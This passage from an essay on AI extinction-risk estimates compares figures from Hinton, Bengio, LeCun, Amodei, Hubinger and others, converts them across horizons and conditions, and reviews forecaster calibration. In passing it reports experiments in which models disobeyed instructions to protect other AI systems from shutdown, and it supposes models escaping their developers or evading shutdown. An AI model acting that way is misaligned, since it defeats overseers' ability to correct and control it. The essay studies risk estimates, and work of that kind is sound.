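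A commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* also had trouble finding a number from LeCun, and asked whether he was on record as saying "zero threat", or even that the risk was below 0.1%. The commenter thought LeCun's position was closer to saying that the problem looks manageable, so people should press ahead and reconsider if things start to look bleak. According to the commenter, LeCun had called a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly superhuman almost overnight, "utterly impossible". Someone could agree with that and still worry about a slower route to disaster.

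In September 2026, LeCun said that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any estimate was a wild guess, according to Axios. This sets a much looser upper limit than the asteroid comparison. If LeCun thinks there is a 1% chance of nuclear holocaust this century, "a lot less likely" might mean 0.1%, ten times the figure on the list. He has not necessarily become more worried, because anything less likely than an asteroid strike is also less likely than nuclear war. But because the newer comparison allows a wider range of estimates, anyone quoting LeCun should use his words and leave out the percentage.

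### LeCun's reasons

LeCun has two main reasons for thinking the risk is low. The first is that today's AI lacks abilities it would need to be dangerous. In a lecture in April 2026, he said language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks they lack a *world model*, a system that predicts the results of possible actions, and that an agent cannot plan properly without one. He expects that in five years we might, at the very best, be convinced we are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

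When Thompson put LeCun's view to Hinton in 2025, Hinton replied that AI was getting better at reasoning and at building world models. Events since then have tended to support him. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its AI in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. It's difficult to see how a system could produce such results without being good at reasoning. These results don't test LeCun's claim about the physical world, but an AI system might do a great deal of harm through computers alone.

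This reason is mostly about timing. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build AI that has world models and can plan. If it succeeds, the limitations that make present systems safe will disappear, and LeCun's confidence will have to depend on his other reason.

LeCun argues that intelligent machines won't want to take over. In 2023, he told the BBC that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Thompson summarized LeCun as saying that AI would turn against people only if they designed bad intentions into it.

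Hinton and Bengio both disagree with this, for somewhat different reasons. Hinton thinks an agent could come to want power simply because power is useful. Bengio agrees, but also thinks developers give machines human traits by training them to imitate what people write. He told 80,000 Hours that models may pick up our drive to survive this way. As evidence, he cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. Such behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the model's own goals, but many people would do the same for each other.

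I think this is the most important disagreement between the three. If LeCun is right that machines will have only the goals we design into them, even superintelligence might be fairly safe in careful hands. The experiments are evidence against his view, although they were run in test situations, on models much weaker than superintelligence.

Some of LeCun's statements conflict less with the others' than they seem to. Goldman reports that LeCun doesn't think *today's* AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Hubinger says almost the same about present models, but still puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%.

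LeCun made his earlier remarks while working for Meta. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion on the premise that language models are a dead end. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him advising people not to listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. He was talking about predictions of mass unemployment, but the remark also applies to claims about extinction. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since investors would have less reason to fund AMI Labs if they thought language models were about to become superintelligent.

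### Other academics who give a figure

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on AI safety at OpenAI while on leave from 2022 to 2024. In an October 2026 interview, he gave a probability of 5–50%, which covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" and AI plays a "causal role". A nuclear war triggered by an AI-generated fake video would presumably count.

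A March 2023 round-up gave Aaronson's estimate as 2% without specifying what the 2% referred to, so it is weak evidence that he has become more worried. Around that time he was writing about a much narrower event. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained why he was not fully convinced that an unaligned AI would sooner or later release self-replicating nanobots and turn everyone to goo.

Several other professors have given much higher figures. David Duvenaud, the former Anthropic team leader, said 85% in April 2025. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said more than 90% the same month. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for action on AI risk, has said 75%. On the best-known public list, Krueger's figure has no date, and none of the three figures has a specified event or time horizon.

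Yampolskiy has given the highest estimates, which the list puts at 99.9% to 99.999999% for the next hundred years. That range leaves humanity between one chance in a thousand and one in a hundred million of avoiding doom. The 99.999999% figure would require him to be almost certain about every step of the argument, including that people won't stop building more powerful AI.

Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that helps fund Bengio's LawZero. Yampolskiy has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts p(doom) above 95%. Both organizations are nonprofits that don't sell AI, but they rely on donors who think the danger is real. The list includes no company job for Krueger.

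### Academics who give no figure

The mathematician Timothy Gowers began studying the risk seriously in 2026, after Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He used to think that AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill humans, and that it was unclear whether AI had any. He now thinks there are well-known answers to his earlier arguments.

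His post contains two percentages that readers could mistake for his own estimate. He asks whether he could look his grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and did nothing about it. He also points out that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1%, whether from 50% to 49.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, would save over eight million lives on average.

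Gowers has ties to both sides of the debate. He sits on the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute and belongs to the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on releasing its results in October.

Sceptics often give no figure either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, responded to the warnings of September 2026 with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He accepts that AI has many real risks. His title implies a probability near zero, but only until about 2030. Someone could agree with him and still accept Hubinger's estimate for the period to 2036 if they expected the danger to come after 2030.

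The psychologist Steven Pinker also accepts some of the concerns. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Someone who makes that distinction can support work to make AI safer without expecting a catastrophe.

A yes-or-no question gives even less information. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. An expert who put the probability at 2% could reasonably have answered yes or no, depending on how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a risk.

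### Records of the main statements

| Detail | Hinton, 2024 | Hinton, 2026 | Bengio, 2023 | LeCun, 2026 | Aaronson, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Not part of the quotation | Whether he agreed with an estimate of more than 10% within ten years | Not part of the quotation | Not part of the quotation | Not part of the quotation |
| **Exact words** | "more than 50%"; "sort of 10 to 20%" | "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Listed as 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom" |
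| **Event** | "The existential threat" | Human extinction | Catastrophe; probably includes severe damage to democracy | Doom, not defined | Humans doom themselves and AI plays a "causal role" |
| **Horizon** | Not stated | Ten years, from the estimate he was asked about | Probably ten years | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Condition** | Not stated | Not stated | Probably no major new regulation | Not stated | Not stated |
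| **Form** | Lower bound for his own view; range after allowing for others' views | Approximate value | Approximate value | Comparison | Range |
| **Date** | June 2024 | 9 September 2026 | July 2023 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| **Occasion** | Question-and-answer session at METR | BBC *Newsnight* | ABC News article | Axios article | Video interview |
| **Speaking for an employer** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
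| **Industry and other ties** | Google until 2023 | Google until 2023 | Founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 | Formerly Meta; now AMI Labs | OpenAI, 2022–2024 |

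## Putting the figures on one scale and comparing the two groups

Amodei's 25%, Hinton's 10–20% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" concern different events over different periods, so a reader has to convert them to the same event, period and conditions before comparing them. Some conversions give a new number, some give only an upper or lower limit, and some require an assumption that the speaker never stated.

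### Converting between events

Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within ten years above 10%, so he must put existential catastrophe in that period above 10% too, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe. Amodei's 25% covers every future that goes "really, really badly", including extinction, so it is consistent with any probability of extinction up to 25%. These two figures therefore don't show which man thinks extinction is more likely.

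We can't work out from Amodei's 25% alone how likely he thinks it is that most people will die, because the right ratio between the two probabilities depends on which outcomes he has in mind. In 2023 Christiano gave 50% to an irreversibly damaged future and about 20% to most people dying. Applying the same ratio to Amodei's 25% would give 10% for most people dying. Hinton gives 10–20% whether the interviewer asks about takeover or extinction, and that ratio of one would leave Amodei at 25%. If Amodei is mainly worried about dictatorship and unemployment, the right ratio might be a twentieth, which would give just over 1%.

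Groups of people also sometimes give a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event that includes it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers gave a median of 5% to AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Researchers asked only about the narrower case where this happens because humans couldn't control the AI gave a median of 10%. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one of the two questions. But if a change of wording can double a median that shouldn't have risen, a small difference between two people's figures for different events means very little.

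### Converting between horizons when the risk is constant

Suppose the risk is the same every year. If the probability of catastrophe over T years is p, the probability of avoiding it for T years is 1 − p, and the probability of avoiding it for S years is (1 − p)^(S/T). The probability of catastrophe over S years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(S/T)

Hubinger's 10% over ten years becomes 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, over thirty years. Tripling it would give 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in the second and third decades even in futures where everyone died in the first.

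| Statement | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Hubinger, 2026:** extinction, more than 10% in 10 years | more than 10% | more than 27% |
| **Hinton, 2024:** extinction, 10–20% in 30 years | 3.5–7.2% | 10–20% |
| **Christiano, 2026:** takeover, roughly 10% in 1 year | 65% | 96% |
| **Yampolskiy:** doom, 99.9% in 100 years | 50% | 87% |

On this assumption, Yampolskiy's near-certain figure leaves humanity an even chance of getting through the next ten years. His ten-year risk would then be lower than Christiano's. That comparison is not reliable, because Christiano was talking about a single unusual year, and the formula applies that year's risk to all ten. Stretching a forecast further beyond its original horizon makes the result depend more on the assumption and less on what the person believes.

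### Converting between horizons when the danger comes with superintelligence

Assuming the same risk every year is reasonable for asteroids, which are as likely to hit in 2030 as in 2050. It is a poor assumption for most of the people here, who expect the danger to come when someone builds superintelligence, which makes the risk more like that of a major operation. A patient with a 5% chance of dying in surgery next spring has about the same risk from it over two years as over ten.

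If all the danger comes when superintelligence arrives, the probability of extinction over a period is the probability that it arrives in that period multiplied by the probability that its arrival kills everyone. We can then convert a figure from one period to another by multiplying it by the probability of arrival in the new period and dividing by the probability of arrival in the old one.

People disagree about how soon that will be. Geoffrey Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed's introduction to a podcast interview with him. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 for a less demanding milestone, assuming it is reached this century. That milestone is AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The table uses one early and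 one late set of probabilities, roughly in line with these two views.

| Assumption | Hubinger's 10% in 10 years, over 30 years | Hinton's 10–20% in 30 years, over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant yearly risk** | 27% | 3.5–7.2% |
| **Late arrival:** 20% within 10 years, 60% within 30 | 30% | 3.3–6.7% |
| **Early arrival:** 80% within 10 years, 90% within 30 | 11% | 8.9–17.8% |

A late arrival gives estimates close to those for a constant risk. If the arrival is early, most of the risk falls in the first decade, so extending Hubinger's horizon from ten years to thirty adds only about one percentage point. An early arrival also makes his figure for the next ten years compatible with Hinton's 2024 range, whereas a constant risk puts it above that range.

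Forecasters seem to expect the yearly risk to be higher in the next few decades than later in the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, a 5% chance by 2050 would grow to about 15% by 2100.

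### Removing a condition

Irving's 50% is a conditional probability, for doom if someone creates superintelligence. To make it unconditional, assume that the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence is 1%. If superintelligence is 90% likely in the next ten years, the overall probability is:

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 45%

If it is only 25% likely, the overall probability is:

0.50 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 13%

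Two people could therefore agree exactly about how dangerous superintelligence is and still give p(doom) estimates of 45% and 13%, because they disagree about when it will arrive.

Irving did not always state the condition that superintelligence is built. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and said that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Most readers would take this as an unconditional forecast. For Irving the difference may be small, because someone who is almost sure that superintelligence is coming will give nearly the same probability with or without the condition. But a reader who thinks superintelligence is only 25% likely can't adopt his 50% as an overall forecast, because even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone,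 that reader's total would be only about 26%.

The conditional figure is more useful for comparing what people think of the technology. If governments paused AI development, as Irving wants, his overall probability for the next ten years would fall, but his conditional 50% might not change.

Conditions matter as much in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Quoting either figure without its condition could make the same experts seem five times more or less worried.

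### Percentage points and odds

Amodei's 25% and the 0.01% that public lists attribute to LeCun are 24.99 percentage points apart. In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 0.01% is 1 to 9,999, so the odds differ by a factor of about 3,300.

Percentage points matter for deciding how much to spend on prevention. In a population of eight billion, a programme that removed a 25% risk of extinction would save two billion lives on average, and one that removed a 0.01% risk would save 800,000. The difference is almost two billion, and it would still be almost two billion if LeCun's figure were 0.001% instead of 0.01%.

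Odds show how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. By Bayes' theorem, a person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a model escapes from its developer's computers, and an observer thinks this is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. Amodei's odds would double from 1:3 to 2:3, raising his probability from 25% to 40%. Someone at 0.01% would go to 0.02%. That person would need about twelve independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach Amodei's original 25%, since twelve doublings multiply the odds by 4,096.

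Converting to odds also makes it easier to see differences near the top of the scale. Tegmark's 90% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% are about ten percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of 111. That difference probably wouldn't change a government's decision about whether to ban superintelligence, but a researcher trying to persuade both men that a new method makes AI safe would find Yampolskiy much harder to convince.

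### Averaging three academics

Suppose a newspaper wants a single number for the three academics who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Take Hinton at 15%, the middle of his usual range, Bengio at 20% and LeCun at 0.01%. The median, or middle value, is 15%. The mean is a third of 35.01%, or 11.7%. The geometric mean of the odds comes from multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root:

(0.176 × 0.25 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0164, which is a probability of 1.6%

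The newspaper could therefore report 15%, 11.7% or 1.6% from the same three answers. The lowest result depends heavily on LeCun's number, which someone else seems to have invented from his asteroid comparison. Other readings of his remarks barely affect the median or the mean.

| Probability given to LeCun | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.0001%:** an asteroid as large as the dinosaurs' hitting this century | 15% | 11.7% | 0.35% |
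| **0.01%:** the figure on public lists | 15% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| **0.1%:** a tenth of a 1% risk of nuclear holocaust | 15% | 11.7% | 3.4% |

Forecasters disagree about which rule is best. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, defends the mean. Suppose one of several experts is right, the others add no information, and you can't tell which is which. The mean is then the probability you should hold. The post also notes that one unreliable answer can move the geometric mean arbitrarily far, while its effect on the mean is limited because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. The geometric mean can also be inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts give each event 50%, 25% and 25%, in a different order for each event. The geometric mean for each event is about 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.5%.

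The argument for the geometric mean is that an extreme answer may reflect real knowledge, which the arithmetic mean throws away. A commenter on the post imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Another commenter says that averages of odds have consistently beaten averages of probabilities on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus.

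For these three academics, the mean or the median is safer. The Metaculus results come from questions on which forecasters enter their own numbers, and here the most extreme number probably isn't LeCun's own. Neither average describes the group well, though, because two of the three put the chance of catastrophe at about one in six and the third thinks it hardly worth considering. Printing all three answers would be more informative.

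The choice of people can matter even more than the choice of rule. If the newspaper replaced LeCun with David Duvenaud, who gives 85%, the median would be 20%, the mean 40% and the geometric mean of the odds 39%. Large samples are just as sensitive to who is in them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50%, compared with 5% for AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023.

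### The figures side by side

The table shows how much we can learn from each statement about the probability that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. Where a speaker gave no time horizon, the upper limit is based on the assumption that they were thinking of at least ten years.

| Person | Connection | What they stated | Extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Anthropic | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | At most 25% |
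| **Hubinger** | Anthropic | More than 10%, extinction in ten years | More than 10% |
| **Mann** | Anthropic | 0–10%, event unclear | At most 10%, if the event includes extinction |
| **Altman** | OpenAI | "very low", extinction | "very low" |
| **Leike** | OpenAI in 2023, now Anthropic | 10–90%, event unclear | No useful limit |
| **Hassabis** | Google DeepMind | "non-zero" | No useful limit |
| **Legg** | Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", extinction within a year of human-level AI (2011) | Depends on when human-level AI arrives |
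| **Christiano** | OpenAI Foundation board | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", takeover in a year | No limit, since people might survive a takeover |
| **Irving** | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% if someone creates superintelligence | 13% or 45%, if superintelligence is 25% or 90% likely |
| **Hinton** | Academic, formerly Google | 10% "not unreasonable", extinction in ten years | About 10% |
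| **Bengio** | Academic | 20%, catastrophe, probably in ten years without major new regulation (2023) | At most 20% without such regulation |
| **LeCun** | Academic, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Below his own figure for nuclear holocaust |
| **Aaronson** | Academic, formerly OpenAI | 5–50%, any self-inflicted doom involving AI | At most 50% |
| **Krueger, Duvenaud, Tegmark** | Academics; Duvenaud formerly Anthropic | 75%, 85%, more than 90%; event and horizon unclear | No useful limit |
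| **Yampolskiy** | Academic | At least 99.9% in 100 years | At least 50%, if doom means extinction and the risk is constant |

Only Hubinger and Hinton gave a probability for this event and period without an explicit condition. Both put it at roughly 10%, although Hubinger's figure is a minimum. But their opinions aren't independent, because *Newsnight* had asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, and it's easier to call someone else's number reasonable than to produce the same one unprompted.

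Amodei and Bengio make the next best pair. In 2023, Amodei gave 10–25% and Bengio about 20% for disasters broader than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both figures as evidence of wide concern about the risk. Bengio was probably thinking of the next ten years, while Amodei gave no period, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They show no sign of a difference between the chief executive and the professor.

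### Spread within the groups and the gap between them

A cruder test includes more people and ignores the mismatches. The lab group consists of current and former staff, with Amodei at 10–25%, Hubinger at 10%, Mann at 0–10%, Legg at 5–50% and Leike at 10–90%. The academic group consists of the eight in the table, with LeCun at 0.01% and Hinton at 10–20%. Because many gave ranges, the test compares the two groups' medians for the lower ends and then for the upper ends.

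| People included | Labs: lower and upper medians | Academics: lower and upper medians |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone listed above** | 10% and 25% | 48% and 63% |
| **Only those who described the event** | 10% and 25% | 10% and 20% |

In the first row, the academics look far more worried than the lab leaders. The second row leaves out the seven people whose figures don't come with a clear definition of doom (Mann, Leike, LeCun, Krueger, Duvenaud, Tegmark and Yampolskiy), and the difference almost disappears. The close match may be luck, since only three people remain in each group. But the large gap in the first row comes from academics whose figures can't be compared with anyone else's.

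Even that gap is small compared with the disagreement among the academics. In odds, the medians in the first row differ by a factor of about five to eight. Bengio's 20% and Krueger's 75% differ by a factor of twelve, and LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures by about ten million. The spread among lab leaders is harder to measure because the best-known ones won't give numbers. Estimates may vary widely even within Anthropic. If Mann's true estimate were 1%, which his range allows, Hubinger's odds would be at least eleven times Mann's.

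Surveys reach far more people and also show little difference between academics and industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found a median of 5% in both. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, with similar shares in academia and industry. Most people in industry don't work at a frontier lab, so these results don't establish what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI believe. But they are evidence against the idea that working for a company by itself makes people much more or less worried.

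### Are the builders more worried, or less?

Most academics would accept that AI could kill everyone, because "could" only means that the probability is not zero. The same statement from people who build AI therefore doesn't show that they fear it more than academics do, though many people concluded after the September 2026 posts that builders fear it more than anyone. Fox Business quoted Coxon's claim that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and Axios asked why we are racing toward a technology "its own builders believe could destroy us".

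Some academic papers have made the claim sound more precise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes estimates of about 10–25% to Altman, Amodei and Musk together. This is Amodei's range. Musk's is similar, but he runs a company outside the three labs considered here. Altman has given no figure in any known statement and has only described the probability of extinction as "very low". Without Altman and Musk, the evidence that lab leaders as a group are highly worried comes from Amodei alone.

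The figures don't clearly support the opposite summary either, that academics warn of catastrophe while companies play down the risk. Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is at least as high as Hinton's, and LeCun, Marcus and Pinker are among the best-known sceptics. Mann's low range and the professors who say 75% or more do seem to fit that summary, as do the answers of Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim, but Hassabis and Ibrahim declined to give a number, which is different from giving a low one.

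If we take Amodei's estimate as 25% and Altman's "very low" to mean 1%, the median for the three lab leaders is Hassabis's estimate, as long as it lies between 1% and 25%. The median for the three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, is 15%. Hassabis refuses to give a number, so we can't tell from the medians which group is more worried.

The public statements support neither summary. They show no reliable difference between the lab leaders and the academics, but they are too few and too poorly matched to rule out a moderate one.

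The evidence is better for a divide between AI safety specialists and everyone else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

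Field also found that the experts' beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. LeCun and Hinton disagree in much the same way, though both are academics who have worked for large technology companies. Hubinger, Irving and Christiano, who all specialize in safety, gave some of the highest estimates among people connected with the labs. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose safety work, so the pattern doesn't show that studying the risk makes anyone more worried about it.

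## Testing whether the figures are calibrated

Researchers check someone's calibration by collecting many of their forecasts, grouping the ones with the same probability, and counting how often the events happened. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because it concerns one event whose outcome we don't know. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as the same people's other forecasts, or how much their answers change when someone rewords the question.

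### Scoring many forecasts, and scoring one

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose two commuters, Ruth and Karim, forecast whether each of ten trains will be late, and two of the trains are.

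| | Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 20% for every train | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| **Karim** | 50% for four trains, including both late ones, and 0% for the other six | (4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) ÷ 10 | 0.10 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but Karim scores better because he had some idea which trains would be late. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

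Hubinger's forecast of extinction in the decade to September 2036 is at least 10%. If humanity survives, a 10% forecast scores 0.01, while a sceptic who says 0.01% scores almost exactly 0. If everyone dies, the scores are 0.81 and 0.9998, but nobody can calculate them. The lower forecast therefore gets the better score whenever scoring is possible, even if the risk was really 50% and humanity was lucky.

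Christiano's forecast of roughly 10% for a takeover within a year is easier to test, because people might survive a takeover and because the year ends in November 2027. But a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Such a year has a 90% chance if Christiano is right and a 99% chance if the true risk is 1%, so a reader who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would end up favouring the lower one by only 52% to 48%. The evidence would build up if Christiano repeated the forecast every year, since ten years in a row without a takeover would have only a 35% chance (0.9^10) if the risk was 10% each year.

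### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world affairs. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained how it tried to make people take the questions seriously. It set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and paid people whose teammates found their arguments useful. For the long-run questions, it asked participants for their own forecasts and also paid them for predicting the others' answers.

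| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Human extinction from any cause** | 1% | 6% |
| **Human extinction caused by AI** | 0.38% | 3% |
| **More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause** | 9% | 20% |
| **The same, caused by AI** | 2% | 12% |

Hinton's estimate of 10–20% for extinction is well above both medians for extinction caused by AI, although it covers a shorter period. The 0.01% that public lists attribute to LeCun is far below both. Amodei's 25% is harder to compare because it covers a broader event than any in the table.

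Hardly any participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear of being proved wrong on distant questions. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

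Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave much lower risks themselves. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of experts who predicted others best put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1.1%, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 32%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. This may mean that the less worried participants understood their opponents' arguments better. But being good at predicting a group's answers doesn't make someone good at predicting extinction, since those answers are just as easy to predict when they are badly wrong.

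### What short-run accuracy says about long-run risk

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH, a set of competition problems** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
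| **Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each group's probability for the Olympiad result as a single forecast, the Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the worst possible score of 1.

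Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to progress faster than it did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and the typical member of either group did far better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

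Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicted no change would also predict no AI catastrophe each year, and would be right until one happened. So the rules' success against forecasters on these questions is no reason to trust them about extinction.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found almost no correlation. This doesn't show that all the long-run estimates are equally good. Karger had said before the results came in that worried and unworried participants made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts, so comparing their accuracy was unlikely to show which side was right.

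Other forecasters who were worried about AI have done well on AI questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters had given more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's research abilities in 2025 were mostly right. So people can hold a high p(doom) without overestimating AI progress. But forecasting test scores well is no reason to trust someone's judgment about whether a superintelligent system would obey us.

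The institute also looked for short-term questions that would settle the dispute. It had 22 people, some who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and others who put it at about 0.1%, argue for 50 to 100 hours each. It then asked how they would change their estimates if particular events happened by 2030. The answer to the best question was expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

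The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent tester such as METR found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and a forecast for 2100 made the sceptics look far less worried than they were.

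Forecasts with long horizons are also harder to trust. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports a New York Fed study in which professional economic forecasters were quite accurate about the near future but overconfident a year or two ahead. For forecasts of ten years or more, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past exercises are hard to learn from, because they rarely allow comparison with a simple rule and gave forecasters little reason to be accurate. If people are also overconfident about AI, figures close to 0 or 100%, such as a sceptic's 0.01% or Yampolskiy's 99.9%, are more doubtful than 10% or 25%.

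### Dated forecasts by the people themselves

Hinton, LeCun, Amodei and Hassabis have all made checkable predictions about AI. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later, and Hinton has since admitted that he got the timing wrong.

LeCun made the opposite mistake in January 2022, when he said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

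Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it works with. It was not true of the software industry as a whole, so whether he was right depends on whose code he meant. A similar ambiguity makes his 25% hard to interpret.

Hassabis said in December 2025 that he expected AGI in five to ten years, so nobody can score that forecast before 2030. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists AGI forecasts of 2026–2027 from Amodei, 2028–2030 from Hinton, and 2040 or later from LeCun. None of these periods has ended, and people will probably disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

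AI researchers have also underestimated the speed of some kinds of progress. In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they estimated that AI would need another 22 years to have a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Three years later, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from its AI.

These examples are too few to show whether any of the four is well calibrated. They also concern AI's abilities, which are only part of a forecast of catastrophe. Someone who had underestimated the speed of progress should expect superintelligence sooner, but would need a separate reason to change their estimate of what it would do.

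### How far the answers depend on the question

If a probability reflects a settled belief, small changes in wording shouldn't affect it much. The 2023 survey tested this by randomly giving each researcher one of three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
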